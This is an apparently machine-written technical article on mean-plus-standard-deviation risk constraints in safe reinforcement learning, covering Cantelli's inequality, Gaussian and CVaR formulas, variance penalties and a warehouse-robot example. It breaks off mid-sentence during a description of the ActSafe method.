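# Mean-plus-standard-deviation objectives in safe reinforcement learning

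## Why a safe average can hide dangerous episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. For a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse, the state might be its position, speed and sensor readings, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be how much closer it gets to the loading dock. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many methods discount the return, so later rewards count for less. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

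In safe reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event, such as a collision or a second spent in a hazard zone, and adds up these costs over the episode separately from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as performing the task well while keeping "expected, probabilistic, or state-wise safety quantities" within acceptable limits. The usual settings are robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) adds the fine-tuning of large language models, where developers want to prevent harmful output while keeping the model helpful.

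A natural way to state a safety requirement is as a probability, for example, that the episode cost must stay within budget in at least 95% of episodes. This requirement, called a chance constraint, is awkward to train on, so a common substitute is a formula that uses the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which are easier to work with. The substitute is only as good as how well it limits the probability of going over budget, and the mean alone barely limits that probability.

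### How a policy learns

Most of the methods in this field are policy gradient methods, which nudge the parameters of the network in whatever direction raises the expected return. Write θ for the parameters and R(τ) for the return of an episode τ. The expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. A change in θ alters the probabilities and leaves the returns alone. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, set out the derivation from there. The gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P, so

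∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · ∇log P(τ; θ)].

The log-probability of an episode is a sum with a term for the starting state, a term for each of the environment's transitions and a term for each action. Only the action terms depend on θ, which leaves

∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a | s)],

where π is the policy and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The program can estimate the right-hand side by running the policy many times and averaging. It needs no model of the environment. In effect, each update makes the actions from high-return episodes more probable.

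The gradient estimate is noisy, and two corrections reduce the noise. The program credits each action only with the rewards that came after it, and it subtracts the average return from that state, as estimated by a learned function called the critic. The result is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behavior in that state. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that a critic makes the gradient estimate less noisy but adds its own approximation error.

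### A budget for the average

The standard mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds costs and a budget d. With J(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected episode cost, the problem is

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many algorithms work on the Lagrangian form of this problem,

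max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

in which the multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One gradient step improves the policy at the current price, the next adjusts the price, and λ tends to rise while the mean cost exceeds the budget and to fall while it does not.

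This formulation is popular largely because it is convenient. Expected cost is a sum over steps, just as expected return is, and Wachi and colleagues point out that the two can be added together when reward and cost share a discount factor. For a fixed λ, the learner can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and run an ordinary algorithm on the result. The probability that an episode ends over budget can't be split into steps this way, because it depends on the episode's total cost. Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work on one such requirement, a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

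### Two routes across a warehouse

Suppose the parcel robot can follow either of two policies. Route A runs down a narrow aisle where the robot always brushes the shelving, so the cost is 20 in every episode. Route B cuts across a loading bay. In 90% of episodes the bay is clear and the cost is 0. In the other 10%, forklifts are present and the cost is 100. Route B is shorter, so it earns a higher return. The budget is 25.

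The mean cost of Route B is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Both routes satisfy the constraint, Route B by a wider margin, and Route B is the better solution to the constrained problem because it has the higher return. Yet one in ten of its episodes has a cost of 100, four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the same cost figures in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to show what a limit on the mean still allows.

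Other statistics differ between the routes. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For Route B, it is 0.9 × (0 − 10)² + 0.1 × (100 − 10)² = 900. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 30 for Route B. It has the same units as the cost, so doubling every cost doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. The 95% quantile is the smallest value c such that an episode has at least a 95% chance of costing c or less. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst α fraction of episodes.

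| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 900 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 30 |
| 95% quantile | 20 | 100 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Episodes within the budget of 25 | 100% | 90% |

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at level 0.1 is within the budget. Route A is tail-safe and Route B is not.

A quantile can also miss severe costs that CVaR reflects. The 90% quantile of Route B is 0 because 90% of its episodes have no cost, and it would still be 0 if a forklift encounter cost 10,000. CVaR at level 0.1 would rise to 10,000. A probability requirement has the same limitation as the quantile, because it restricts how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much.

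The Lagrangian method does not prevent this. For Route B, J_C − d is −15, so λ falls. It would fall by the same amount for a policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. Tightening the budget does not help either. If a designer cuts it from 25 to 15, Route A no longer qualifies, but Route B still does.

Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for the mean-cost problem, on a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost budget of 25. Over three training runs, with 100 test episodes each, the mean cost averaged 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. The CPO policies also did poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms reached about 25 by letting even their mean cost exceed the budget. Such episodes are also hard to learn about because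 they are rare. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for this kind of risk, notes that rare events leave some cost estimates based on little data.

### Where the penalty goes

A designer who wants spread to count can put it in either of two places. The return penalty changes the objective to

maximize J − kσ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the return and k, the risk weight, sets how much it matters. Some methods penalize the variance instead. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), for instance, maximizes the expected return minus β times its variance. The cost-side version leaves the objective alone and tightens the constraint to

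J_C + kσ_C ≤ d,

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the episode cost.

On the two routes the cost-side constraint does what the designer hoped. Route A scores 20 whatever k is, and passes. Route B scores 10 + 30k and fails once k exceeds 0.5; at k = 1 it scores 40. (Choosing k to match a stated probability takes assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution.)

The return penalty may not reflect the danger. If Route B earns the same reward whether or not the forklifts are out, its return has a standard deviation of zero, and Route B scores higher on J − kσ for every k. The designer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward so that bad episodes lower the score. But enough extra deliveries can then offset a collision, since only the cost-side constraint keeps danger separate from reward.

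Prashanth and Fu give another reason to prefer a constraint, which is that the people who must set a limit often find it easier to interpret than a risk weight. For example, a traffic engineer might ask that delays be 99% likely to stay under an hour.

The return penalty also counts unusually high returns against a policy. Suppose one policy returns 10 in every episode and another returns 10 in 90% of episodes and 60 in the rest. The second policy has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 15, so at k = 1 it scores 0, while the steady policy scores 10. The steady policy scores higher even though the other never returns less and sometimes returns six times as much. The penalty lacks monotonicity, and Luo and colleagues observe that most practical measures of variability lack it.

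The same flaw exists on the cost side, though it is less worrying there. A policy with a cost of 20 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 18 and a standard deviation of 6. At k = 2 it scores 30 and fails, even though its cost never exceeds that of Route A, which passes. The policy is rejected needlessly, and some return is perhaps lost. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) offers an alternative, the semideviation, which counts only deviations above the mean cost.

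### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The literature uses "surrogate" for two different things, and Tetteh and Fleming use it for both. A risk surrogate, such as J_C + kσ_C ≤ d, is a formula in the mean and the standard deviation or variance that stands in for a probability requirement. An update surrogate uses the current policy's data to estimate what the objective or constraint will be after a small change to the policy.

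*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the update surrogate in the loss function of PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used safe-learning algorithm. For each recorded action, the algorithm divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. It then subtracts λ times the action's cost advantage from its reward advantage and multiplies the result by this ratio. It repeats the multiplication with the ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1 and uses the smaller of the two products, so a favorable change in the policy doesn't raise the estimate any further once the ratio leaves the band.

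An update surrogate becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the one that gathered the data, and smaller steps reduce the error. More careful optimization does not fix a risk surrogate, however. At k = 0.4, Route B scores 22, within the budget of 25, but it still exceeds the budget in one episode out of ten, even if the learner knows the mean and standard deviation exactly.

### From portfolios to policies

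Pairing a mean with a measure of spread comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) objected that an investor who cares only about expected return would put everything into the single security with the highest expected return. He proposed treating expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, and called a portfolio efficient if no other offered more expected return for the same variance or less. He noted that using the standard deviation instead still leads to a choice among the efficient portfolios. Markowitz recalled in *Harry M. Markowitz* that variance "came to mind" while he was reading in the library one afternoon, and no safety requirement lay behind the choice.

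Unlike the investor in that model, who chooses once, a policy has to choose at every step. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave formulas for the variance of the return in that setting and discussed maximizing the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The paper also showed that dynamic programming, which builds a good policy out of good continuations, does not work in the usual way for variance. In Sobel's example, two policies each have a fixed return from either of two states. The first policy yields 1 from the first state and 2 from the second, while the second policy yields 0 and 2. If a random step leads to either state with equal chance, and later rewards are halved, the first policy returns 0.5 or 1, a variance of 1/16, and the second returns 0 or 1, a variance of 1/4. The variances differ even though every continuation had zero variance,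 because the variance of the whole return also depends on the gap between the continuations' means. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that variance, unlike expected reward, does not add up over time.

Policy gradients offered a way around this because they need only a direction of improvement. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, derived gradients for the variance of an episode's total reward and proved that their algorithms converge to a local optimum. They settled for a local optimum because finding a globally optimal policy is computationally intractable in many of these problems, even with a complete model of the environment. They listed return minus a multiple of the standard deviation among their criteria, and tested the algorithms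 on portfolio management.

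## Turning a required probability into a formula

The constraint J_C + kσ_C ≤ d does not specify the risk weight k, and Route B satisfied it when k was only 0.4. The right k depends on the required probability of staying within budget and on what the designer assumes about the distribution of costs. Below, X is the cost of an episode, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and ε is the largest acceptable probability of going over budget, so ε = 0.05 for a 95% requirement.

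### A bound for every distribution

Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by k or more standard deviations:

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²), for k > 0.

The proof is short. Write t for kσ and pick any number u ≥ 0. Whenever X − μ is at least t, the square (X − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of that square over all episodes is σ² + u², because the cross term 2u(X − μ) averages to zero. A quantity that is never negative and has average m can reach a level L in at most a fraction m/L of episodes, since otherwise those episodes alone would push the average above m. Therefore

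P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

This holds for every u. The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²). Substituting t = kσ gives 1/(1 + k²).

Suppose a policy satisfies μ + kσ ≤ d. Every episode that goes over budget then costs more than μ + kσ, so the probability of such an episode is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε and solving for k gives

k = √((1 − ε)/ε).

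For a 95% requirement, k is √19, or about 4.36. A policy with μ + 4.36σ ≤ d stays within budget in at least 95% of episodes, whatever the shape of its cost distribution, provided μ and σ are the true values rather than estimates.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training algorithm called Canary on this result. They use the squared form of the constraint, (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², which contains the variance and no square root. Squaring loses the sign of d − μ, so they also require μ ≤ d. Without this condition, a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode would pass with a budget of 25.

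*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) had already brought the inequality to safe reinforcement learning, for industrial processes that must respect several limits at once. The method first splits the joint requirement into one per limit, because the probability of breaking at least one limit is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. This can make the requirement on each limit much stricter. If five limits must all hold in 95% of episodes and the designer divides the 5% equally, each limit may be broken in at most 1% of episodes, and k rises from 4.36 to 9.95. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026) applies the inequality to groups of agents and adds margins for errors in the mean and variance.

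Tangri and Calliess point out that no bound based on the mean and variance alone can be tighter, so a better proof would not give a smaller k. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the distribution that reaches this limit. It takes the value μ + kσ with probability ε and μ − σ/k otherwise. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 30 and ε = 0.1, those values are 100 and 0, which is Route B's distribution. No policy with that mean and standard deviation has a worse 10% tail.

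### The Gaussian rule

Designers can use a much smaller k if they assume that the cost is Gaussian. A Gaussian cost exceeds its mean by more than k standard deviations with probability ε when k = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) gives formulas for k with and without the Gaussian assumption, and for two assumptions in between: √(1/(2ε)) for symmetric distributions, and two-thirds of that for symmetric distributions with a single peak. The table shows the values of k from each formula.

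| Assumption about the cost | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance only (Cantelli) | 3 | 4.36 | 9.95 |
| Symmetric | 2.24 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 1.49 | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

The gap widens as the requirement gets stricter, because a Gaussian tail shrinks exponentially while Cantelli's bound shrinks only as 1/k². Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% adds 0.7 standard deviations under the Gaussian rule and 5.6 under Cantelli's.

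If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, far more episodes can go over budget than the designer intended. For the Gaussian values of k chosen for targets of 10%, 5% and 1% of episodes over budget, Cantelli's inequality gives worst-case rates of 38%, 27% and 16%.

For Route B, the Gaussian 95% bound is 10 + 1.64 × 30, or about 59.3. With a budget of 60, Route B would pass the Gaussian test for a 95% requirement, even though 10% of its episodes cost 100. The Cantelli bound is 140.8, so Route B would fail that test. The Cantelli bound is higher than Route B's maximum cost of 100 because it uses only the mean and standard deviation, and a policy that costs 3.1 in 95% of episodes and 140.8 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation as Route B.

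Route B is an extreme case, but Tangri and Calliess have evidence that the costs of trained policies can also be far from Gaussian, even when they add up many small amounts. In their EcoAnt task, a simulated four-legged robot runs as fast as possible on a limited battery, and the cost is the total energy it spends in an episode. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the trained policies' mean cost. A Gaussian cost would exceed such a budget about once in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was 0.2%, about two million times higher. In PointGoal, a navigation task, the budget was 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual rate was 30,000 times the Gaussian prediction.

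At the same distances, Cantelli's inequality, the worst-case rule, gives limits of 2.6% and 3.8%. The observed rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, so the limits were too high by factors of about 13 and 3.5 in the two tasks. This error is far smaller than the Gaussian one and is in the safe direction.

### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

Some designers put the budget on CVaR at level α instead of on a probability. This leads to a formula of the same kind with a different coefficient. For a Gaussian cost,

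CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The coefficient is the average of a standard Gaussian over its top α fraction. If z is the point where that fraction begins, the integral of xφ(x) from z upward is φ(z), and dividing by α turns the integral into an average. At α = 0.1 the coefficient is 1.755, at 0.05 it is 2.06 and at 0.01 it is 2.67.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, trained robots under this constraint. They justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that estimating the CVaR of a general distribution from samples takes a lot of computation. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, call the formula a "mean-std" constraint and use α to set the level of caution. At α = 1, the formula reduces to the mean cost.

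The worst-case coefficient is √((1 − α)/α), and a short argument shows why. Divide the episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest. If the worst group averages m above the overall mean, the rest must average αm/(1 − α) below it to balance. The gap between the two groups alone contributes

αm² + (1 − α) · (αm/(1 − α))² = m² · α/(1 − α)

to the variance, and any spread within the groups adds more. So m² · α/(1 − α) can't exceed σ², and m is at most σ√((1 − α)/α). The limit is exact when neither group has any spread of its own.

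Route B is such a case at α = 0.1, since the worst tenth of its episodes each have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. The worst-case coefficient is 3, which gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, the true CVaR. The Gaussian formula gives 62.65. A designer who relied on the Gaussian formula with a CVaR budget of 65 would accept Route B, although its true CVaR is more than 50% over budget.

The worst-case coefficient for CVaR is the same as Cantelli's k with α in place of ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, credits this result to Zymler and colleagues in 2013. A designer who uses Cantelli's k therefore also gets a CVaR guarantee. For example, a policy with μ + 3σ ≤ d stays within budget in at least 90% of episodes, and the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within budget too.

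A Gaussian CVaR constraint gives much weaker protection than its name suggests. At α = 0.1 it sets k = 1.755, and without the Gaussian assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 24.5% of episodes go over budget. Someone judging a policy trained "with a CVaR constraint" should therefore check how the developers computed CVaR. If they used the mean and standard deviation, they did not constrain the tail directly.

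### Multiplying the variance

Other methods multiply the variance. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, maximize the expected return minus k times its variance. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the same penalty in a constraint,

μ + kσ² ≤ d,

where X is the largest cost at any single step of the episode. Both papers attach a probability to the formula.

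That probability follows from Cantelli's inequality. Since kσ² equals kσ times σ, adding k variances to the mean is the same as adding kσ standard deviations. Replacing k with kσ in the inequality gives

P(X ≥ μ + kσ²) ≤ 1/(1 + k²σ²).

The right-hand side now depends on the variance of the policy, which changes throughout training. To get one figure for all policies, Zhao and colleagues replace σ² with ψ, the smallest variance that any available policy has. No policy has a smaller variance, so none has a weaker guarantee, and the bound holds with a confidence of at least

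1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1).

The proof assumes that ψ is greater than zero, and for any fixed k, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero as ψ does. A confidence of 95% requires k = 4.36 when ψ = 1, but k = 43.6 when ψ = 0.01. In the warehouse, Route A always costs exactly 20, so ψ is zero and there is no meaningful guarantee for either route, even though Route A is perfectly predictable.

A variance multiplier k that guarantees 90% confidence for one policy can guarantee much less for another. For Route B, k = 0.1 gives 10 + 0.1 × 900 = 100, the same as the mean plus three standard deviations, so the guaranteed confidence is 90%. Suppose another policy has a cost of either 23.5 or 25.5 with equal probability. Its mean is 24.5 and its variance is 1, so at k = 0.1 it scores 24.6 and passes with a budget of 25, even though half of its episodes go over budget. The guaranteed confidence for this policy is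 only 1%, because 0.1 times its variance is a tenth of a standard deviation. With three standard deviations, it would score 27.5 and fail.

When k multiplies the variance, the guarantee also depends on the units of cost. Suppose Route B's costs are seconds in a hazard zone and someone converts them to minutes. The standard deviation goes from 30 seconds to 0.5 minutes, and the variance from 900 to 0.25. With k still at 0.1, the bound drops from 100 seconds to 11.5 seconds and its confidence from 90% to 0.25%, even though the robot behaves exactly as before. The designer would have to multiply k by 60 to keep the original guarantee. A weight on the standard deviation doesn't need to change, because three standard deviations is the same distance in any unit.

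In practice, designers tune k. Zhao and colleagues compared several values on the Atari game Riverraid and found that a moderate one did better than very small or very large ones. Tuning can improve a policy's scores, but the chosen k corresponds to a stated probability only if the designer also knows ψ.

### When a better policy gets a worse score

In the warehouse, the constraint accepted Route A but could reject a policy that never cost more than Route A. A larger k makes this flaw worse. A policy that costs 10 in every episode scores 10, whatever the value of k. A policy that costs either 10 or 0 with equal chance has a mean and standard deviation of 5, so it scores 20 at k = 3.

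*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* defines a risk measure as monotonic if a loss that is never larger than another never gets a higher score. The mean plus k standard deviations is not monotonic, and the failure is not confined to contrived cases. Take a policy that always costs c, and let it avoid the cost entirely in a fraction p of episodes. Its mean becomes c(1 − p) and its standard deviation becomes c√(p(1 − p)). The new score is higher than c whenever

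k > √(p/(1 − p)).

At k = 3, if a policy avoids the cost with a probability between 0 and 0.9, it scores worse than a policy that never avoids it. A policy whose cost never exceeds c can score as badly as about 2.1c at k = 3 and about 5.5c at k = 9.95, the value for a 99% requirement.

A mean-plus-standard-deviation objective can hinder learning. If training starts from a policy that always incurs the cost, the first successes at avoiding it raise the standard deviation faster than they lower the mean. The score gets worse, so an update based on it may push the policy back toward incurring the cost. The score improves only once the policy avoids the cost routinely.

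With Cantelli's k, the flaw causes needless rejections but never a false pass, so the probability guarantee still holds. CVaR computed from the full distribution is monotonic and gives both policies in the example a score of 10 at α = 0.1. The Gaussian CVaR formula gives the second policy 5 + 1.755 × 5, or about 13.8, so it shares the standard deviation's flaw.

### Choosing a form

When a requirement's stated probability matters, the worst-case form is the natural default. It assumes only that the cost has a finite variance and that the designer knows the mean and variance accurately. The Gaussian form also assumes that the tail of the cost distribution, where there are the fewest recorded episodes, matches a bell curve at the relevant probability. The variance form assumes a known minimum variance and fixed units. A designer who inherits a variance penalty can convert it by multiplying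 its k by the policy's current standard deviation and looking up the result in the table, but has to repeat the conversion whenever the standard deviation changes.

Safety costs rarely meet the assumptions behind the table's two intermediate rows. At 95%, assuming a symmetric cost with a single peak cuts k from 4.36 to 2.11, but a collision cost is usually zero and never negative, with occasional large values.

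The worst-case form rules out many acceptable policies. With a budget of 25 and a mean cost of 10, a 95% requirement limits the standard deviation to 3.4 under Cantelli's rule and 9.1 under the Gaussian rule. For 99%, the limits are 1.5 and 6.4. Any policy that satisfies Cantelli's constraint also satisfies a CVaR constraint at the same level, and any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint meets the probability requirement, but neither implication holds in reverse. Route B just meets a 90% requirement with a budget of 25, but it scores 100 under both the Cantelli and CVaR constraints and so fails them.

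Tangri and Calliess measured this effect in training. In a grid-world task called IcyLake, they varied the permitted violation rate and found that Canary's policies had violation rates two to four times lower than permitted. In their main comparison, with a permitted rate of 2%, Canary earned an average reward of 0.67 on IcyLake, compared with 0.93 for a method that constrains CVaR using a learned cost distribution. But Canary met the requirement more reliably, in 87% of training runs compared with 53% for the other method.

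Some of the loss comes from the optimizer rather than the inequality. On IcyLake, 22 of Canary's 30 runs ended with policies that satisfied the Cantelli constraint with room to spare, so they could have earned more reward without violating it. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with the constraint still violated. A permitted rate of 2% gives k = 7, and the policies' mean cost was never 7 standard deviations below the budget. The inequality therefore did not guarantee the 2% rate for any of them, and the low rates of 0.2% and 1.1% were due to those particular cost distributions.

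Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that in some tasks Cantelli's constraint is too strict for any policy to satisfy, even though some policies meet the probability requirement. Lowering k to the Gaussian value would make the constraint satisfiable again, but the formula would no longer guarantee the required probability, so the designer would need separate evidence about the tail.

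## Deciding which variance to penalize

A probability requirement concerns the total cost of an episode, so the σ in μ + kσ ≤ d should be the standard deviation of that total. Many methods use the standard deviation of some other quantity, often because it is easier to estimate. Cantelli's inequality still holds, but its guarantee then applies to that other quantity.

| Quantity | What limiting its spread protects against | What it can miss |
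|---|---|---|
| Total episode cost | Episodes that go over budget | One severe moment in a cheap episode |
| Discounted future cost from a given state and action | High costs from that point on | Costs already incurred, costs far ahead |
| Reward or cost at each step | Sharp swings during an episode | Episodes that are bad throughout |
| Largest single-step cost | One severe event | Small costs that add up |
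| Disagreement among learned models | Mistakes due to too little data | Chance variation, errors the models share |

### Calm from every starting state

Episodes usually begin in different states. Write X for the episode cost and s₀ for the starting state. The law of total variance splits the variance of X in two:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | s₀)] + Var(E[X | s₀]).

The term E[Var(X | s₀)] is the average spread among episodes that share a starting state, and Var(E[X | s₀]) is the spread between the mean costs of different starting states. With m = E[X | s₀], the within-state term equals E[X²] − E[m²] and the between-state term equals E[m²] − E[X]², so they add up to E[X²] − E[X]², the variance of X.

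Suppose the parcel robot on Route B can see from its starting position whether there are forklifts in the loading bay. The cost is always 0 from a clear start and always 100 from a forklift start. Cost doesn't vary within either starting state, so the within-state term is zero and all 900 units of variance lie between the states. A designer who computes μ + kσ separately for each starting state and averages the results gets 10 for any k, but the correct score is 10 + 30k.

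If the robot can't see the bay from the start, all its episodes begin in the same state and the 900 units move into the within-state term. The danger is the same whether or not the robot can see the bay, so a method that penalizes only within-state spread gives a result that depends on the robot's sensors.

The designer could instead set a stricter requirement, that the constraint hold in every starting state. Route B then fails, because its score from a forklift start is 100. It stays within a budget of 25 in 90% of all episodes, but in none that begin with forklifts in the bay. The stricter requirement may be the right one if people work in the bay on forklift days, because the clear days don't make them any safer. Zhao and colleagues keep the overall requirement in their state-wise method and limit both terms.

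A similar mismatch arises when a critic estimates the spread of future cost from a given state and action, because this spread leaves out the cost already incurred. If the robot has used 20 of its budget of 25, a future cost with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 looks low, but the episode will almost certainly go over budget. The designer has to compare the future cost with the remaining budget. Discounting adds another mismatch, since with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size, and one 300 steps ahead for 5%.

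### Adding up the steps

Per-step standard deviations, unlike expected costs, can't generally be added to get the value for the whole trajectory. The sum is correct only if the steps are perfectly correlated. Variances can be added, but only if the steps are uncorrelated. For 100 independent steps that each have a standard deviation of s, the total has a variance of 100s² and a standard deviation of 10s. Adding the standard deviations would instead give 100s, which would raise the safety margin under Cantelli's 95% rule from 43.6s to 436s.

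The gap shrinks if the steps are positively correlated. When every pair of steps has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

s√(100 + 9,900ρ),

which is 33s at ρ = 0.1, 71s at ρ = 0.5 and 100s at ρ = 1. The sum of the deviations is never too small, so using it can make a constraint needlessly strict but not unsafe. Assuming independence is the dangerous shortcut. At ρ = 0.1 it gives less than a third of the true deviation, and safety costs often are correlated, since a robot in a hazard zone at one step is usually still there at the next.

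### Reward at each step

In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) proposed penalizing the variance of single-step rewards, which they call reward volatility. This is the variance of the rewards pooled from all steps of all episodes, with later steps given less weight through discounting. The motive came from finance, where a bank may need steady daily results as well as steady annual ones. Volatility is also easier to work with than the variance of the return, which also depends on correlations between steps. The squared distances of the rewards from the mean add up over steps just as rewards do, so a critic can learn their sum in the usual way.

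Bisi and colleagues proved that volatility, ν², limits the variance of the return:

Var(return) ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the return is therefore at most 100ν. This bound is loose, much like adding up the standard deviations of 100 steps. If the rewards at different steps were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7.1ν.

Low volatility thus guarantees a low return variance, but a policy with higher volatility may have a steadier total. Suppose each warehouse episode lasts 100 steps and each step costs either 0 or 1. On Route A the robot brushes the shelving on exactly 20 steps. On Route B every step costs 1 when forklifts are present and 0 otherwise. Leaving out discounting, the two measures rank the routes in opposite order:

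| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the cost at each step | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Limit on the episode's standard deviation (100 × the step deviation) | 40 | 30 |
| True standard deviation of the episode cost | 0 | 30 |

The limit holds for both routes and is exact for Route B, where the steps of an episode are perfectly correlated. But a designer who penalized per-step variance would favor Route B, which goes over budget.

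Researchers disagree about which measure is flawed in such cases. Bisi and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which two policies both have a return of zero, but one has 100 times the volatility of the other because its rewards swing further, reaching as low as −10. Return variance is zero for both. If the more volatile policy earned even slightly more, a mean-variance objective would always favor it, which Bisi and colleagues consider a failure to account for short-term risk.

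Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, consider the same kind of case and blame volatility. In their maze, one path to the goal has a reward of −1 at every step and a fixed reward at the end, so its return never varies. When they raise the goal reward from 10 to 20, the per-step variance goes from 10 to about 36.4. These numbers match a path with ten steps at −1 and one at the goal. The mean reward per step rises by only 0.91, so if the weight on the variance is above about 0.034, a more valuable goal makes the path's score worse. (The penalty also causes trouble during training.)

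Which variance to penalize depends on the safety requirement. A trader who must stop after one bad day needs a limit on short-term swings, but per-step variance is the wrong quantity to penalize for a robot with a cost budget per episode.

### The worst single step

Some requirements apply to each moment separately. A self-driving car should never get too close to a pedestrian, even if the total cost of the trip is low. Zhao and colleagues therefore constrain the largest single-step cost in an episode. A maximum doesn't normally add up over steps, so they include the largest cost so far in the state and count only the amount by which each step increases it. These increases add up to the maximum, so standard methods for sums apply. For example, if the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 8, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 3, which add up to 8.

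The maximum step cost does not measure how long the danger lasts. With step costs of 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 both in every Route A episode, where the total is 20, and in every forklift episode on Route B, where the total is 100. A designer who cares about both severity and duration needs two constraints.

### Chance and ignorance

The spread discussed so far comes from randomness in the environment or the policy. A learner also faces model uncertainty because it does not know exactly how the environment behaves. The law of total variance separates the two if we condition on the unknown environment instead of the starting state. The average variance within each possible environment measures chance variation, and the variance of the mean cost across environments measures model uncertainty.

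Suppose the designer trains five models of the loading bay that estimate the probability of forklifts at 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and so predict mean costs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for Route B. The variance between these predictions is 2, while the average variance within the models is 898. A constraint that adds three standard deviations of the predictions to their mean gives 10 + 3 × 1.41, or about 14.2, so Route B passes with a budget of 25. With more data, the disagreement between the models shrinks and the bound approaches 10, but the robot still has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten.

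A bound of this kind, unlike Cantelli's, accounts for the possibility that the true mean cost is higher than its estimate. This matters most early in training, when the learner has to try policies for which it has little data.

#### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) uses model uncertainty to keep a policy safe while it learns. Its theoretical version models the environment with a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The deviation is small near past data and larger elsewhere. ActSafe treats an environment as plausible if, for every state and action, the next state lies within β standard deviations of the prediction. It allows a policy only if the policy's highest expected cost across all plausible environments is within budget.

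ActSafe starts from policies already known to be safe. It first runs the safe policies that visit the most uncertain parts of the environment. The new data shrink the set of plausible environments, which lowers the worst-case costs and lets more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe maximizes reward among the safe policies.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within budget. The proof assumes that

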